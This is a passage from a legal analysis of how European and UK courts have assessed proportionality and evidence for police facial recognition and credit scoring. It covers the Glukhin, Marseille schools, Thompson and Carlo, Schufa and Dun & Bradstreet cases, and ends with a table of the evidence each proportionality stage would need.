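The judges had "strong doubts" about the quality of the Russian law, which did not limit the situations in which police could use the technology or the people they could use it on. But they decided the case on whether its use was necessary. They called the measures "particularly intrusive" and said that live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification. Glukhin's offence was minor, and Russian law did not class it as criminal. He had not blocked traffic, damaged anything or endangered anyone. The judges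 had already held that his conviction violated his freedom of expression, so the police had used a very intrusive method to enforce an unjustified penalty. The judges unanimously found that Russia had also violated Article 8.

None of this required evidence about the model. The software had apparently found the right man, and proof that it never made mistakes would not have helped Russia, because more accurate software would only have made protesters easier to find.

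The court did not compare facial recognition with other ways of identifying Glukhin. It quoted the European regulators' guidelines, under which authorities should assess alternatives such as extra staff, more frequent policing or better street lighting, but did not use this list in its own reasoning. It did not need to compare alternatives, because the aim was too weak to justify the technology even if nothing else would have worked.

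That also limits how far other claimants can rely on the case. The European Court of Human Rights said it was deciding only Glukhin's case, not the use of facial recognition in general, and it accepted that the fight against organised crime and terrorism depends heavily on modern methods of identification. A police force looking for a suspected murderer could easily distinguish its case from Glukhin's.

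### School gates in Nice and Marseille

The case with the clearest alternative to facial recognition came from the south of France. In December 2018 the regional council of Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur decided to test facial recognition at the entrances of two high schools, one in Nice and one in Marseille. It had asked the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, for help the year before, but according to Hogan Lovells' *Facial recognition challenged by French administrative court*, the CNIL had not authorised the experiment. The system was meant to help staff let in only authorised pupils and to prevent the theft or misuse of identity cards, as the commentary *First Ever Decision of a French Court Applying GDPR to Facial Recognition* explains.

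The alternative way to achieve these aims was to have a member of staff check cards. Cards can be stolen or lent, but if they carry a photograph, the person checking them will catch most of the cheating. The CNIL opposed the plan in October 2019. It considered the system neither necessary nor proportionate, because most of the pupils were minors and the only purpose was to make entry smoother and more secure, according to AFP's *La Cnil s'oppose à la reconnaissance faciale à l'entrée des lycées* (2019).

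On 27 February 2020, the Marseille administrative court annulled the region's decision in *La Quadrature du Net et autres* (Tribunal administratif de Marseille, 2020), a case brought by campaigners, parents and a teachers' union. Statewatch's *First Success Against Facial Recognition in France* reproduces a statement from the lead claimant, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net. The statement gives two reasons for the annulment: only the schools, not the region, had the power to take the decision, and the pupils could not freely give the consent the system relied on while they were under the school's authority.

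A third reason for the ruling is closer to a test for less intrusive means. IAPP's *French court rules against schools school facial recognition plans*, which also relied on La Quadrature du Net, reports that the court found the gates breached the GDPR's rules on proportionality and data minimisation. Data minimisation means an organisation may process only the data it needs for its purpose, and a school doesn't need facial measurements if it can check who is entering without them.

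The region's lack of power would have been enough to annul the decision, so the ruling is better evidence of where the less intrusive means argument works than of how thoroughly the court examined it. The argument didn't depend on how the software worked internally. Even gates that recognised every pupil perfectly would have collected biometric data from children to do a job that staff could do with cards.

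### How the aim decides the comparison

Whether a less intrusive measure would be enough depends a lot on how the court describes the aim. In the school case, the aim was to control who came in, which cards can do. In Cardiff, the High Court described one of the aims as identifying people on a watchlist as they passed. No ordinary method does that on the same scale, so nearly every alternative fails when the aim is defined that way.

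The judges could have described the aim more broadly. The police's report on the Queen Street deployment, quoted in the *Appellant's Replacement Skeleton Argument*, gave the purpose as reducing the number of outstanding suspects. The court could then have asked how many suspects the same officers would have found in a day of ordinary enquiries. The cameras might have helped them find more, since the force said they saved a lot of time, but the police would have had to produce figures.

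The less intrusive means stage therefore matters where an ordinary method would plainly do the same job. An authority can also lose because its aim is weak, as in the Moscow case, though usually before the court needs to look for an alternative. In most police uses of facial recognition, the aim is serious and officers have no equivalent method, so the stage has seldom made any difference.

The less intrusive means test could be more useful if courts compared different versions of the same system. The police can nearly always use a shorter watchlist, a higher similarity threshold or fewer hours of scanning, and a judge can assess these options without understanding the software. South Wales Police could have reported which watchlist each true match and each arrest came from over the whole trial. If the long lists of minor suspects had produced few arrests and many false alerts, the force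 would have had to explain why it needed them.

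## Will judges hear evidence about how a system behaves? Thompson and Carlo v Metropolitan Police

South Wales Police had 919 people on its watchlist for Queen Street in 2017. The Metropolitan Police's watchlists held 15,537 people on average between September 2024 and May 2025, when the force scanned about 1.7 million faces in 130 deployments. A challenge to its policy reached the High Court in January 2026. The claimants offered an expert's estimate of how much of London the policy allowed the cameras to cover, but the judges refused to admit it. *AI and Policing*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, noted that English courts had not discussed AI in public decision-making since *Bridges*, more than five years earlier. Lawyers will therefore want to know whether the refusal affects expert evidence about automated systems generally or only this claim.

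### A match with the wrong brother

Shaun Thompson volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that patrols London to keep young people away from violence. On 23 February 2024 he walked past a police camera near London Bridge, and police stopped him because the software had matched him to his brother. The brother was wanted for breaching bail after allegedly causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist but questioned him anyway and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints. They stopped after checking the brother's record on the police computer, and a photograph of Thompson's passport on his phone confirmed who he was. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight* adds that the stop lasted over 20 minutes and that officers inspected him for scars and tattoos.

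This mistake is easy to explain, because the software measures how alike two faces are and brothers often look alike. Without understanding the neural network, a court could have asked how often the software confuses relatives, or what officers should do when they doubt an alert.

The case never reached those questions. Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. Carlo had stayed away from a protest at the King's coronation because the police had announced they would use the cameras there. The police then replaced their policy and paid Thompson a settlement. Before the hearing, the claimants dropped their original grounds and instead challenged the new written policy, dated 11 September 2024, which had not existed when officers stopped Thompson.

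### What the claimants left out

The claimants accepted that the police may use live facial recognition and may write a policy for it. They argued only that this policy gave officers too much freedom over where to put the cameras, and so lacked the quality of law. Their barrister, Dan Squires, confirmed that they raised no issue of justification or proportionality (paragraph 15). Nor did they raise the equality duty (paragraph 145), on which Bridges had won. The judges therefore had to decide whether the scope of the power was "in practice dependent on the will of those who apply it", a test they took from Lord Sumption.

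Squires had also represented Bridges, who won on quality of law but lost on proportionality. That may be why the claimants in London chose the narrower argument. The choice was sensible given the precedents, but it made much of what they wanted to prove legally irrelevant.

The new policy was also harder to attack on this ground than the one in *Bridges*. It allows the cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect major events and infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests a listed person is likely to be. The argument was mostly about crime hotspots. An area about 300 to 500 metres across qualifies if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for the local police command area. To apply this test, the force divided London into hexagons 400 metres wide and scored each one on the number of crimes there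 over three years, the harm they caused, and the number of days on which they occurred. Cameras may also stand on access routes within about 300 metres of a hotspot.

### How much of London?

Martin Utley, a professor of operational research at University College London, modelled what these rules would permit. He normally applies such mathematics to healthcare and claimed no experience of policing. He first estimated that the new policy would let the police use cameras in 85 per cent of the area they serve.

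Lindsey Chiswick, the senior Metropolitan Police official responsible for the technology, replied that Utley had included houses, back gardens and the River Thames. He had also treated everything within 300 metres of a hotspot as an access route. Her team removed places where a camera could not physically go and arrived at 7.6 per cent. Utley then commissioned a mapping company to measure roads, tracks, paths and roadsides, and reduced his estimate to 62 per cent.

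| Estimate | Within hotspots | Access routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utley, all land | 47% | 38% | 85% |
| Police, usable public space in hotspots | 7.6% | Not given | 7.6% |
| Utley, roads and paths | 52% | 10% | 62% |

The last two totals are less contradictory than they look because they seem to be shares of different areas. The police calculated the usable public space in hotspots as a share of the whole of London, including gardens and the river. Utley's 62 per cent seems to be a share of the roads and paths. His denominator is more useful for estimating how much of an ordinary walk could take someone past a camera.

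The two sides also disagreed about how much of London lies in a hotspot before excluding gardens. Utley put it at 47 per cent and the police at 25. The figures may differ because the policy lets an area qualify on either its crime rate or its rise in crime. If the top quarter of areas on each measure barely overlap, together they cover nearly half of London, whereas a single combined score, like the one the police use for their hexagons, selects only a quarter. If so, the written policy lets the police treat considerably more of London as a hotspot than they currently do, but the court didn't try to find out whether this was the explanation.

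### Why the court refused the reports

The judges had agreed to read the disputed evidence provisionally and decide afterwards whether to admit it. English civil procedure restricts expert evidence to what is "reasonably required to resolve the proceedings". Since judicial review resolves only points of public law, Holgate and Farbey held that an expert's report must be reasonably required to resolve one of those points (paragraph 185). They repeated the 2019 ruling in *R (AB) v Chief Constable of Hampshire* that expert evidence rarely meets this test.

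They had several objections to Utley's reports. He had modelled only the location rule for crime hotspots, leaving out the limits on who may go on a watchlist and the requirement that a senior officer authorise each deployment. The claimants said the police could pick virtually any crowded place in London, but their solicitors had never asked Utley to study crowds. His results also depended largely on defining hotspots by the top quarter instead of, say, the top tenth, and the claimants had not challenged that choice.

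Most importantly, the judges saw "no inherent link" between the area a policy covers and its lawfulness. A policy covering most of London might be lawful, and one covering very little might be unlawful. They were partly right, because a clear rule can apply everywhere. But a location rule that excluded almost no streets would hardly restrict where officers put the cameras, and the lack of such a restriction was one of the defects in *Bridges*. Utley's percentages were therefore relevant, but they were only weak evidence of that defect, because even his higher figure left 15 per cent of the area off limits and the policy had other restrictions.

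The judges quoted a passage from Lord Sumption that gives a better reason for the refusal. He wrote that if the question is how much discretion is too much, "the only legal tool ...". Whether 62 per cent of London is too much is that sort of question, and the claimants had given up their proportionality argument.

The judges were strict with the police too. They refused to admit Chiswick's final statement, which answered Utley's last report, and compared the exchange to a game of ping pong. But they relied on her previous statement, which used the force's published data to show that hotspots are not always crowded, and they called her observations on this point "powerful". About 97 faces a minute had passed the camera at a shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush, and fewer than nine a minute in Thornton Heath.

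So the judges did listen to evidence about how the police use the system when the evidence addressed the argument before them. But two locations don't show what is typical. Utley could have used the same published data to check whether the police generally favour crowded places, which would have been much closer to what the claimants were trying to prove.

### The blank form

The policy contains its own proportionality test. Before authorising a deployment, an officer must decide whether it is likely to achieve a policing objective, whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same objective (in which case the officer should refuse), and whether it strikes a fair balance. The guidance also says that the more people a deployment affects, the less likely it is to be proportionate. Officers must therefore consider how many people a deployment affects, which the Court of Appeal declined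 to do in *Bridges*.

The claimants said all this merely stated the law and asked for it to be followed. Holgate and Farbey disagreed (paragraphs 224 to 227). They pointed to practical examples in the guidance, such as the greater privacy people expect near a clinic or school and the risk of deterring people from a protest. They called it "an effective safeguard against arbitrary outcomes".

They had seen only a blank copy of the authorisation form (paragraph 134). A blank form shows which questions officers must answer, which may be enough in a dispute about the quality of the rules. It doesn't show what officers write, whether they ever seriously consider an alternative, or whether anyone has refused a deployment. The court thus counted the police's duty to assess proportionality in the policy's favour, although no judge in the case assessed proportionality. The completed forms would be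 an obvious request in a future claim.

The judgment also contains a mistake that evidence about the software should have prevented. Some people on a crime hotspot watchlist, such as those wanted by the courts, may have no connection with the place where the cameras are. The judges reasoned in paragraph 223 that, as long as the list can locate somebody, adding these names causes "no more or less intrusion" on innocent people. But in paragraph 136 they had recorded laboratory results in which a watchlist ten times as long produced about ten times as many false matches. The High Court had overlooked the same effect in *Bridges*. In this case the figures were in evidence and undisputed, but nobody seems to have connected them to the legal argument.

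### Discrimination and newer technology

Squires suggested that the police might use the cameras disproportionately in areas where ethnic minorities live. The judges accepted in paragraph 210 that a policy with a discriminatory effect could lack the quality of law, so statistics about effects can matter even in a claim this narrow. But they found Squires's point "no more than faintly asserted" and rejected it, calling the submissions thin.

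Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, considered this a missed opportunity. The claimants had not contested the police's laboratory study, which found no statistically significant difference in error rates by race or gender, and the judges were not referred to its text. But even equal error rates wouldn't answer Squires's point, which concerned where the police put the cameras. To support that point, the claimants needed to compare the deployment sites with the population of London.

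Big Brother Watch (2026) reported that Black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of the scans South Wales officers made with handheld facial recognition, although they made up 7 per cent of the population. The force should have to explain such a large gap, but a court would still want to know who was present where officers used the devices and why they chose to scan each person.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that intervened in the London case, asked the judges to reconsider how intrusive facial recognition is in light of developments since 2020. This mattered because the more intrusive a measure is, the more precise the rules governing it must be. The software still worked in the same basic way, and on the evidence before them the judges were not persuaded that the technology or anything else relevant had changed significantly (paragraph 206). They declined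 to speculate about where permanent cameras, like those recently installed in Croydon, might lead.

Their description of the software is fair, but its use had grown enormously. According to Big Brother Watch, 4.2 million faces were scanned in London in 2025. Scale could make little difference to the court's answer, because *Bridges* had held that a negligible effect does not become weightier when it affects more people.

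### A closed door or the wrong claim?

A government lawyer could quote the judgment against almost any expert who has tested a public body's software. The rule on expert evidence is in general terms, and the court warned that irrelevant evidence wastes its time and the other side's money. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), which is not part of the court's reasons, describes Utley's reports as addressing the policy's "geographical reach or effectiveness" rather than its lawfulness, which suggests that effectiveness is never a legal matter.

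The judges were also unwilling to look at how the police applied the policy. Squires pointed out that some watchlists, each with about 10,000 to 17,000 names, were exactly the same size, and inferred that officers had reused them in different places. The judges agreed that coincidence didn't easily explain this, but reached no conclusion because the point concerned the policy's application and the claimants had not pleaded or prepared it properly (paragraph 203).

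The claimants brought evidence for a claim they hadn't made. Holgate and Farbey tied relevance to the pleaded case throughout, and said expressly that a challenge to foreseeability is not a challenge to proportionality. If a claimant does challenge proportionality, judges have to decide it for themselves, and they need to know what the measure achieves and whom it harms, so evidence on those matters would be reasonably required. In *Bridges*, where the claimant argued proportionality and the equality duty, the courts considered evidence from an expert on facial recognition and an officer's count of false alerts.

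*Just saying…*, by Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, suggests that the judges were hinting that somebody should raise the missing issues. One is whether the cameras are worth the effort. The Commission's statistician calculated that a deployment identified, on average, 0.06 per cent of the people on the watchlist, or about nine people. The paper asks whether the same officers would have achieved more by other means, a comparison missing from the earlier facial recognition cases. It also notes that the police delete each watchlist after use, so nobody can check later how officers compiled it or whom the cameras missed.

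A proportionality claim might fail. The judges remarked that whether it is effective policing to list people who have no connection with the location is not "in itself a question for this court". In a proportionality case they would have to consider effectiveness, but they would probably defer considerably to the police. The best claimant would be someone officers stopped after the software wrongly matched them under the current policy. There are few such people, since the police recorded only 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025.

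Money is another difficulty. The claimants wanted Farbey to cap what they would have to pay towards the police's costs if they lost at the amount they had raised for the case. Proops and Hogarth (2025), barristers for the police, reported that she refused in September 2025 because Big Brother Watch could reasonably be expected to add money from its own reserves. A campaign group that commissions tests of facial recognition software therefore risks paying for its own experts and part of the cost of the police's reply.

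Thompson announced on the day of the judgment that he would appeal, according to Big Brother Watch's *Responding to live facial recognition judgment*, and the group began raising money for the appeal. It is unclear whether he has filed it or whether the Court of Appeal has given permission. In November 2026, when 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trialling handheld facial recognition, Big Brother Watch called on the police to halt new deployments until Parliament had legislated, but did not mention the appeal. If the appeal goes ahead, the judges could reconsider whether the policy leaves officers too much discretion and whether Utley's reports were relevant to that question. They would be unlikely to decide whether the cameras are proportionate, because the claimants never asked the High Court to decide that.

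## Is an explanation of a score a review of the model? Schufa and the credit-scoring cases

When a bank turns someone down over a credit score, that person often learns only that the score was low. In Germany and Austria, people in this position have used the GDPR to demand more, and courts have given them a right to an explanation of how a company arrived at their score. The judges in these cases have seldom had to ask whether a score predicts anything, whether it treats different groups fairly, or whether lenders need it.

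### A ban with three exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The GDPR's preamble gives the example of a website that automatically refuses an application for credit. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, the CJEU (2023) treated the article as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it (paragraph 52), although the article reads like a right that each person has to claim.

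A company may still leave a decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in. Article 15(1)(h) entitles anyone who faces such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Much of the credit litigation has been about what that phrase means.

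A court applying Article 22 asks whether a machine made the decision and how seriously the decision affects the person, not whether the decision was good. The ban therefore covers an excellent score that a bank follows automatically, but not a very inaccurate one that bank staff give little weight.

### When a score is already a decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after Schufa had supplied negative information about her. She asked Schufa to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. Schufa told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. She complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she went to the administrative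 court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

Article 22 didn't apply to Schufa if, as it argued, only its customers took decisions. The CJEU worked through three conditions. First, there has to be a decision, and the judges thought this word broad enough to cover calculating a probability (paragraph 46). Second, the decision has to rest solely on automated processing, which the judges accepted because nobody disputed that Schufa's scoring is profiling (paragraph 47). Third, it has to affect the person significantly. The judges relied here on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (paragraph 48). They concluded that producing a score is itself a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

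They also wanted to close a gap (paragraphs 61 to 63). If only the bank's refusal counted, Schufa would have no duty to share its information about the score, and the bank, which might have that duty, would generally lack the information. *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (Blasek 2025) describes the same deadlock from the customer's side, with the bank and Schufa each pointing to the other.

In *OQ*, the court decided whether Article 22 applied. It did not apply a proportionality test or examine the model. The judgment does not list the model's factors, give its error rate, or compare its performance with a loan officer's, because the judges did not need this information to decide the case. The finding about "almost all cases" shows how much banks trust the score, but they could trust a bad score just as much.

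The Wiesbaden court could later have examined the model more closely. Because producing the score was a decision, it was unlawful unless an exception applied, and the court thought only section 31 of Germany's data protection act could authorise it. That section lets a lender use a score only if the data behind it are demonstrably relevant to the prediction, on the basis of a "scientifically recognised mathematical statistical method". This requirement is the closest thing in the case to a quality standard for the model. But the court seriously doubted that section 31 was compatible with EU law, partly because it regulates how lenders use scores and not how agencies produce them.

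The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether section 31 qualified as an authorising law. It said that such a law must require appropriate statistical procedures, steps to minimise errors, and protection against discrimination (paragraph 66). If section 31 qualified, the German court would still have to check whether Schufa met the conditions in this case (paragraph 72). A judge would have had to examine the quality of the scoring only in that event, because without an authorising law Schufa would be breaking the ban however good its scores were.

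### Reviewing the data that go in

On the same day, the CJEU decided two joined cases about people whom German courts had released from their remaining debts after insolvency. The public insolvency register shows these releases for six months, but Schufa copied the entries and kept them for three years. The CJEU held that a credit agency may not keep the information longer than the public register does, as PwC Deutschland's *EuGH* (2023) reported.

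This time the judges applied something like the proportionality test. Schufa relied on the GDPR's rule that a company may process data without consent for a legitimate interest. Under that rule, the interest must be worth protecting, the processing must be strictly necessary for it, and the interests of the person concerned must not outweigh it. These requirements correspond roughly to legitimate aim, less intrusive means and fair balance in the proportionality test.

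Lenders have an interest in knowing about a past insolvency. But the law releases people from old debts so that they can take part in economic life again, which is hard if lenders keep seeing the insolvency and hold it against them. The German legislature had decided that the public needs the information for only six months, and the CJEU took this as the point after which the person's interests prevail. For the first six months, when the entry is in both the public register and Schufa's files, the CJEU left the balancing to the German court. Lenders can consult the register during that time, so it is fair to ask why Schufa's copy is necessary.

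The judges could do all this without knowing how Schufa's model used the entry. Their answer also did not depend on how much a two-year-old release from debt improves a prediction, because the legislature's six-month period gave them a benchmark. Most of the data in a credit file have no such benchmark.

German courts have reviewed other data in a similar way. In October 2025 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on mobile phone companies' practice of passing customers' contract data to Schufa even when the customers had done nothing wrong. Critics objected that most of these customers pose no risk of fraud or default. According to Loschelder (2025), the court saw no milder means that would work equally well against fraud. The same court also overturned a Cologne ruling on how long Schufa may store records of unpaid bills. The permitted period depends on where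 the information came from and sometimes on special circumstances, according to heise's *Credit data storage*.

In credit scoring, courts test for less intrusive means by asking whether a company may hold a particular kind of data. A court can exclude one kind of data after another without learning whether the remaining data predict anything.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading case on explanations began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost her ten euros a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had concluded from an automated assessment that she could not be relied on to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, citing trade secrets, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic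 data "equal weighting".

CK then tried to have the judgment enforced, but the city of Vienna refused because it thought the agency had already given her enough information. When she challenged this refusal, the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the agency had told the truth.

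There was reason to check, because the score the agency had shown CK suggested very good credit standing, yet the phone company had turned her down for poor credit.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Court of Justice held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result (paragraph 57). The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data (paragraph 58). Providing a complex formula or a description of every step does not satisfy this duty, because most people could not understand either (paragraph 59). A company can't excuse itself by saying its calculations are too complicated (paragraph 61). The agency would also have to explain any difference between the score it had shown CK and the one behind the refusal (paragraph 65).

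The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept an explanation that tells the person how far different data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62). For example, the company might tell CK that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for longer. A company can work this out by changing one entry and running the program again, even if the program is a neural network whose inner workings nobody can explain.

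That makes *Dun & Bradstreet* considerably easier for opaque models to satisfy than *Ligue des droits humains*, where the same court warned that it might be impossible to understand why a self-learning system reported a passenger. The rulings differ partly because the earlier case was about police powers and required judges to be able to examine the criteria themselves. But if telling people how different data would have changed their credit score counts as an explanation, a government will surely argue that the same kind of explanation is enough for an airline passenger.

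The ruling is sensible for helping CK understand her score, because she could have done little with a formula. But the expert's list was also meant to let somebody check the agency's account. A statistician can recalculate a score from the formula and the data, but not from two paragraphs of plain language. The CJEU did not forbid companies from also disclosing a formula, but it quoted official guidance that they need not disclose the full algorithm. CK would therefore receive an account she can understand but mostly has to take on trust, even though the agency had apparently misled her before.

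### Opening the trade secret to a judge

Credit agencies have long defended their methods as trade secrets. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted this for Schufa's formula in 2014, as Blasek notes. Austrian law went further and, as a rule, denied people access whenever access would endanger a trade secret.

The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because a legislature may not decide the outcome of a balancing exercise in advance (paragraph 75). A company that wants to keep information secret from a customer must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the customer may see (paragraph 76). No such confidential inspection took place in the SyRI case.

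The CJEU expressly told national courts to apply proportionality here, but in weighing the person's interest in knowing against the company's interest in secrecy. A judge might have the complete formula and rule only on who else may read it. If the judge noticed that one of the weights made no sense, that would be a good reason to let CK see it, but the procedure would not require anyone to correct it.

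Most judges cannot tell whether a formula works by reading it. They would need an expert, test data and a reason to check. Inspecting the formula in private may also shut out the claimant. EU trade secrets law partly solves this problem in lawsuits over stolen secrets. A court may restrict access to documents and hearings to a few people, but they must include at least one person from each side and both sides' lawyers. The CJEU did not say whether courts should do the same for credit scores.

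### How German courts applied the rulings

The *OQ* judgment left claimants with a problem of proof. Article 22 covers a score only if a lender draws strongly on it, and an unsuccessful applicant cannot see how the lender reached its decision.

Many German courts held this against the applicant. OLG München (2025), the higher regional court in Munich, rejected a claim because the claimant had not shown that any decision rested on the score. It added that the GDPR requires courts to weigh interests case by case and does not justify a general ban on scoring. An order in an appeal from Augsburg, *Kein Anspruch auf Unterlassung der Erstellung automatisiert verarbeiteter Scorewerte* (2025), held that a score has no effect on a person as long as nobody else learns of it. Another argument for the strict view was that credit agencies can't see how a bank makes its decisions either, so courts should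 not expect them to supply the missing facts.

The higher regional court in Dresden ruled the other way in four cases. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them in detail. In October 2023, a man received a letter from Schufa with a table of every score it had sent to companies in the previous year. The table graded types of data, such as earlier payment problems or the length of his credit history, on a scale that started at "++". His estimated probability of paying ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent in enquiries from the same bank, and the letter did not explain why. The court ordered Schufa to disclose the weights of the most influential criteria and to explain how meaningful the score was. It considered whether the score had harmed him irrelevant.

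n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported that on 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice set aside the rulings against Schufa and sent the four cases back to Dresden. The judges agreed that calculating a score is a decision, but held that a person can demand an explanation only if a third party relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Schufa says it calculates its basic score purely for the person's own information. If that is true, Schufa does not have to explain that score.

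The court then made the harm much easier to prove. According to Pfitzer, claimants need only show that Schufa sent a score to a company and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. Judges will presume that the score was largely responsible for the decision unless Schufa casts doubt on that. The court expressly departed from the stricter approach of six appeal courts, including Munich's. It rejected the objection that banks have a legal duty to assess borrowers themselves, because that duty does not establish how much weight banks give the score in practice.

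This is close to what Lord Sales proposed for English judicial review, and is a reasonable answer to the argument that Schufa can't see how a bank makes its decisions. Schufa has a contract with the bank and can ask. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, since banks also refuse people whose income is too low, but the bank should be able to say so easily in those cases.

Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, thought the ruling raised the hurdles for consumers, whereas the lawyer Pfitzer thought it made their task considerably easier. Both are right, because consumers must now prove more than was required in Dresden but less than in Munich. Austrian case law also makes the right depend on an automated decision, and it treats a credit report as one if the report plays a decisive role in someone else's decision.

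If the Dresden court finds that there was an automated decision, Schufa's 2023 letter was not enough. Schufa would have to explain the criteria behind the grades, how it weights the types of data against each other, and obvious puzzles such as the widely differing scores for one bank. It could not refuse with a blanket reference to trade secrets. The letter described a method that Schufa began replacing in March 2026, according to Huertas's *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. But the court was interpreting the GDPR, which also applies to the new score.

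Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomed the presumption but called the rest of the ruling a fatal mistake, because people can look at the calculation only after they have lost the loan or the flat. She thought this reduced the right of access to a tool for limiting damage afterwards. Her objection is strong for someone who wants to know what counts against them before applying for a mortgage. It is weaker as an argument about public control of scoring, because even under the Dresden court's more generous rule, people would have learned about their own scores but not how well the scores predict.

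According to Pfitzer, the Federal Court of Justice held that the GDPR right of access does not cover how meaningful a score is, because information about the scientific soundness of a scoring model goes beyond that right. New German rules on scoring, due to take effect on 20 November 2026, came too late for these cases.

### What an explanation can prove

An invented score shows how much this leaves out. Suppose a lender gives every applicant 50 points, adds 2 for each year at the current address, adds 15 for no missed payments in the past three years, and subtracts 5 for each credit application in the past year. Anyone with fewer than 60 points gets no loan. Anna has lived at her address for one year, has missed no payments and has applied for credit three times, so she scores 50 + 2 + 15 − 15 = 52.

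The lender explains the refusal by changing her data one entry at a time:

| Anna's data | Points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 52 | Refused |
| Two applications for credit instead of three | 57 | Refused |
| One application instead of three | 62 | Accepted |
| Five years at her address instead of one | 60 | Accepted |

This is a good explanation by the CJEU's standard. It is short and true, and Anna can use it. If two of the three applications belong to someone with the same name, she can have her record corrected and get the loan. If she was only comparing offers, she can argue that careful borrowers shouldn't lose points for doing that. Companies do mix up records, and many people only want a correction.

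But the explanation doesn't show whether the score is accurate. Suppose the lender had once, as an experiment, given loans to 1,000 people with fewer than 60 points and 1,000 with 60 or more. The score would be informative if 200 of the low scorers and 40 of the high scorers failed to repay, but useless if 80 people in each group did. Anna would receive the same table either way, because the table depends only on the lender's rule and her data.

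The same is true of fairness. The lender has no data on nationality, so changing Anna's nationality would not change her score. But people who have just moved to the country cannot have lived at an address there for long. If newcomers have been at their address for one year on average and everyone else for six, newcomers start ten points behind. That gap might be justified if length of residence predicts repayment, and it might be unlawful discrimination if it doesn't. Neither Anna nor a judge could see the gap from her table, so they would have to compare the scores of many people.

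The table also doesn't show whether the lender needs all these data. A score based on missed payments alone might predict just as well, and it would be less intrusive because the lender could stop collecting addresses and applications. To find out, someone would have to test both scores on the same past borrowers.

It also matters who chooses which data to change. The lender could truthfully tell Anna about the applications and leave out the address, because the answer about applications sounds more respectable. If Anna could choose, she might ask what happens when she moves to a richer street or changes her first name. A judge could have an expert run thousands of such changes on the data of many applicants, which would turn the explanation into a test of the model. The CJEU mentioned the effects of changed data only as something a company might tell the person, and did not give that person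 the right to choose the changes.

### A complaint about the model itself

The GDPR may offer another way to examine the model. A data protection authority can demand all the information it needs from a company, and its staff are bound to secrecy. In *OQ*, the CJEU referred to its insolvency ruling of the same day and held that courts must fully review an authority's decision on a complaint (paragraph 34). It rejected Schufa's argument that a court should check only whether the authority had dealt with the complaint properly. If someone complained that a score rests on poor statistics and the authority rejected the complaint, a court would therefore have to consider the substance of the complaint.

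The company would also bear part of the burden of proof. Under Article 5(2) of the GDPR, a company must be able to demonstrate that it processes data lawfully, fairly and accurately. Hesse's commissioner seems to have reversed this burden by rejecting OQ's complaint because it was "not established" that Schufa had broken the German rules on scoring, although the commissioner was in a much better position than OQ to establish this.

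It is uncertain whether such a complaint would succeed. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and a company could reply that a probability is not inaccurate merely because one person with a low score would have repaid. The better complaint would be about everyone given the same score. If Schufa tells a bank that people with a certain score repay in 90 per cent of cases, it should be able to show from past loans that about 90 per cent of borrowers with that score did repay.

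## What evidence would each stage of the test need?

A lender can check a credit score against records of who repaid. Courts could ask for a similar check on most automated systems, but a single accuracy figure is not enough, because each stage of the proportionality test concerns a different question. The legitimate aim stage requires no evidence about the software, but the authority should still commit to a specific aim at that point, because courts must assess the later evidence against it.

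| Stage | Evidence needed | Example for police cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Results with the system and without it | Wanted people whom the same officers find on days with and without cameras |
| Less intrusive means | Results of a milder version | Arrests and false alerts with a shorter watchlist or a higher threshold |
| Fair balance | How many people the system affects, how badly, and who they are | Faces scanned, false alerts by group, length of stops, errors that officers catch |

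Much of this evidence concerns people and procedures. The Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) recommends examining human inspection and data management as well as the data and the algorithm. The London police have published or disclosed enough figures to show how much a court can learn from such evidence.

### Arrests compared with what?

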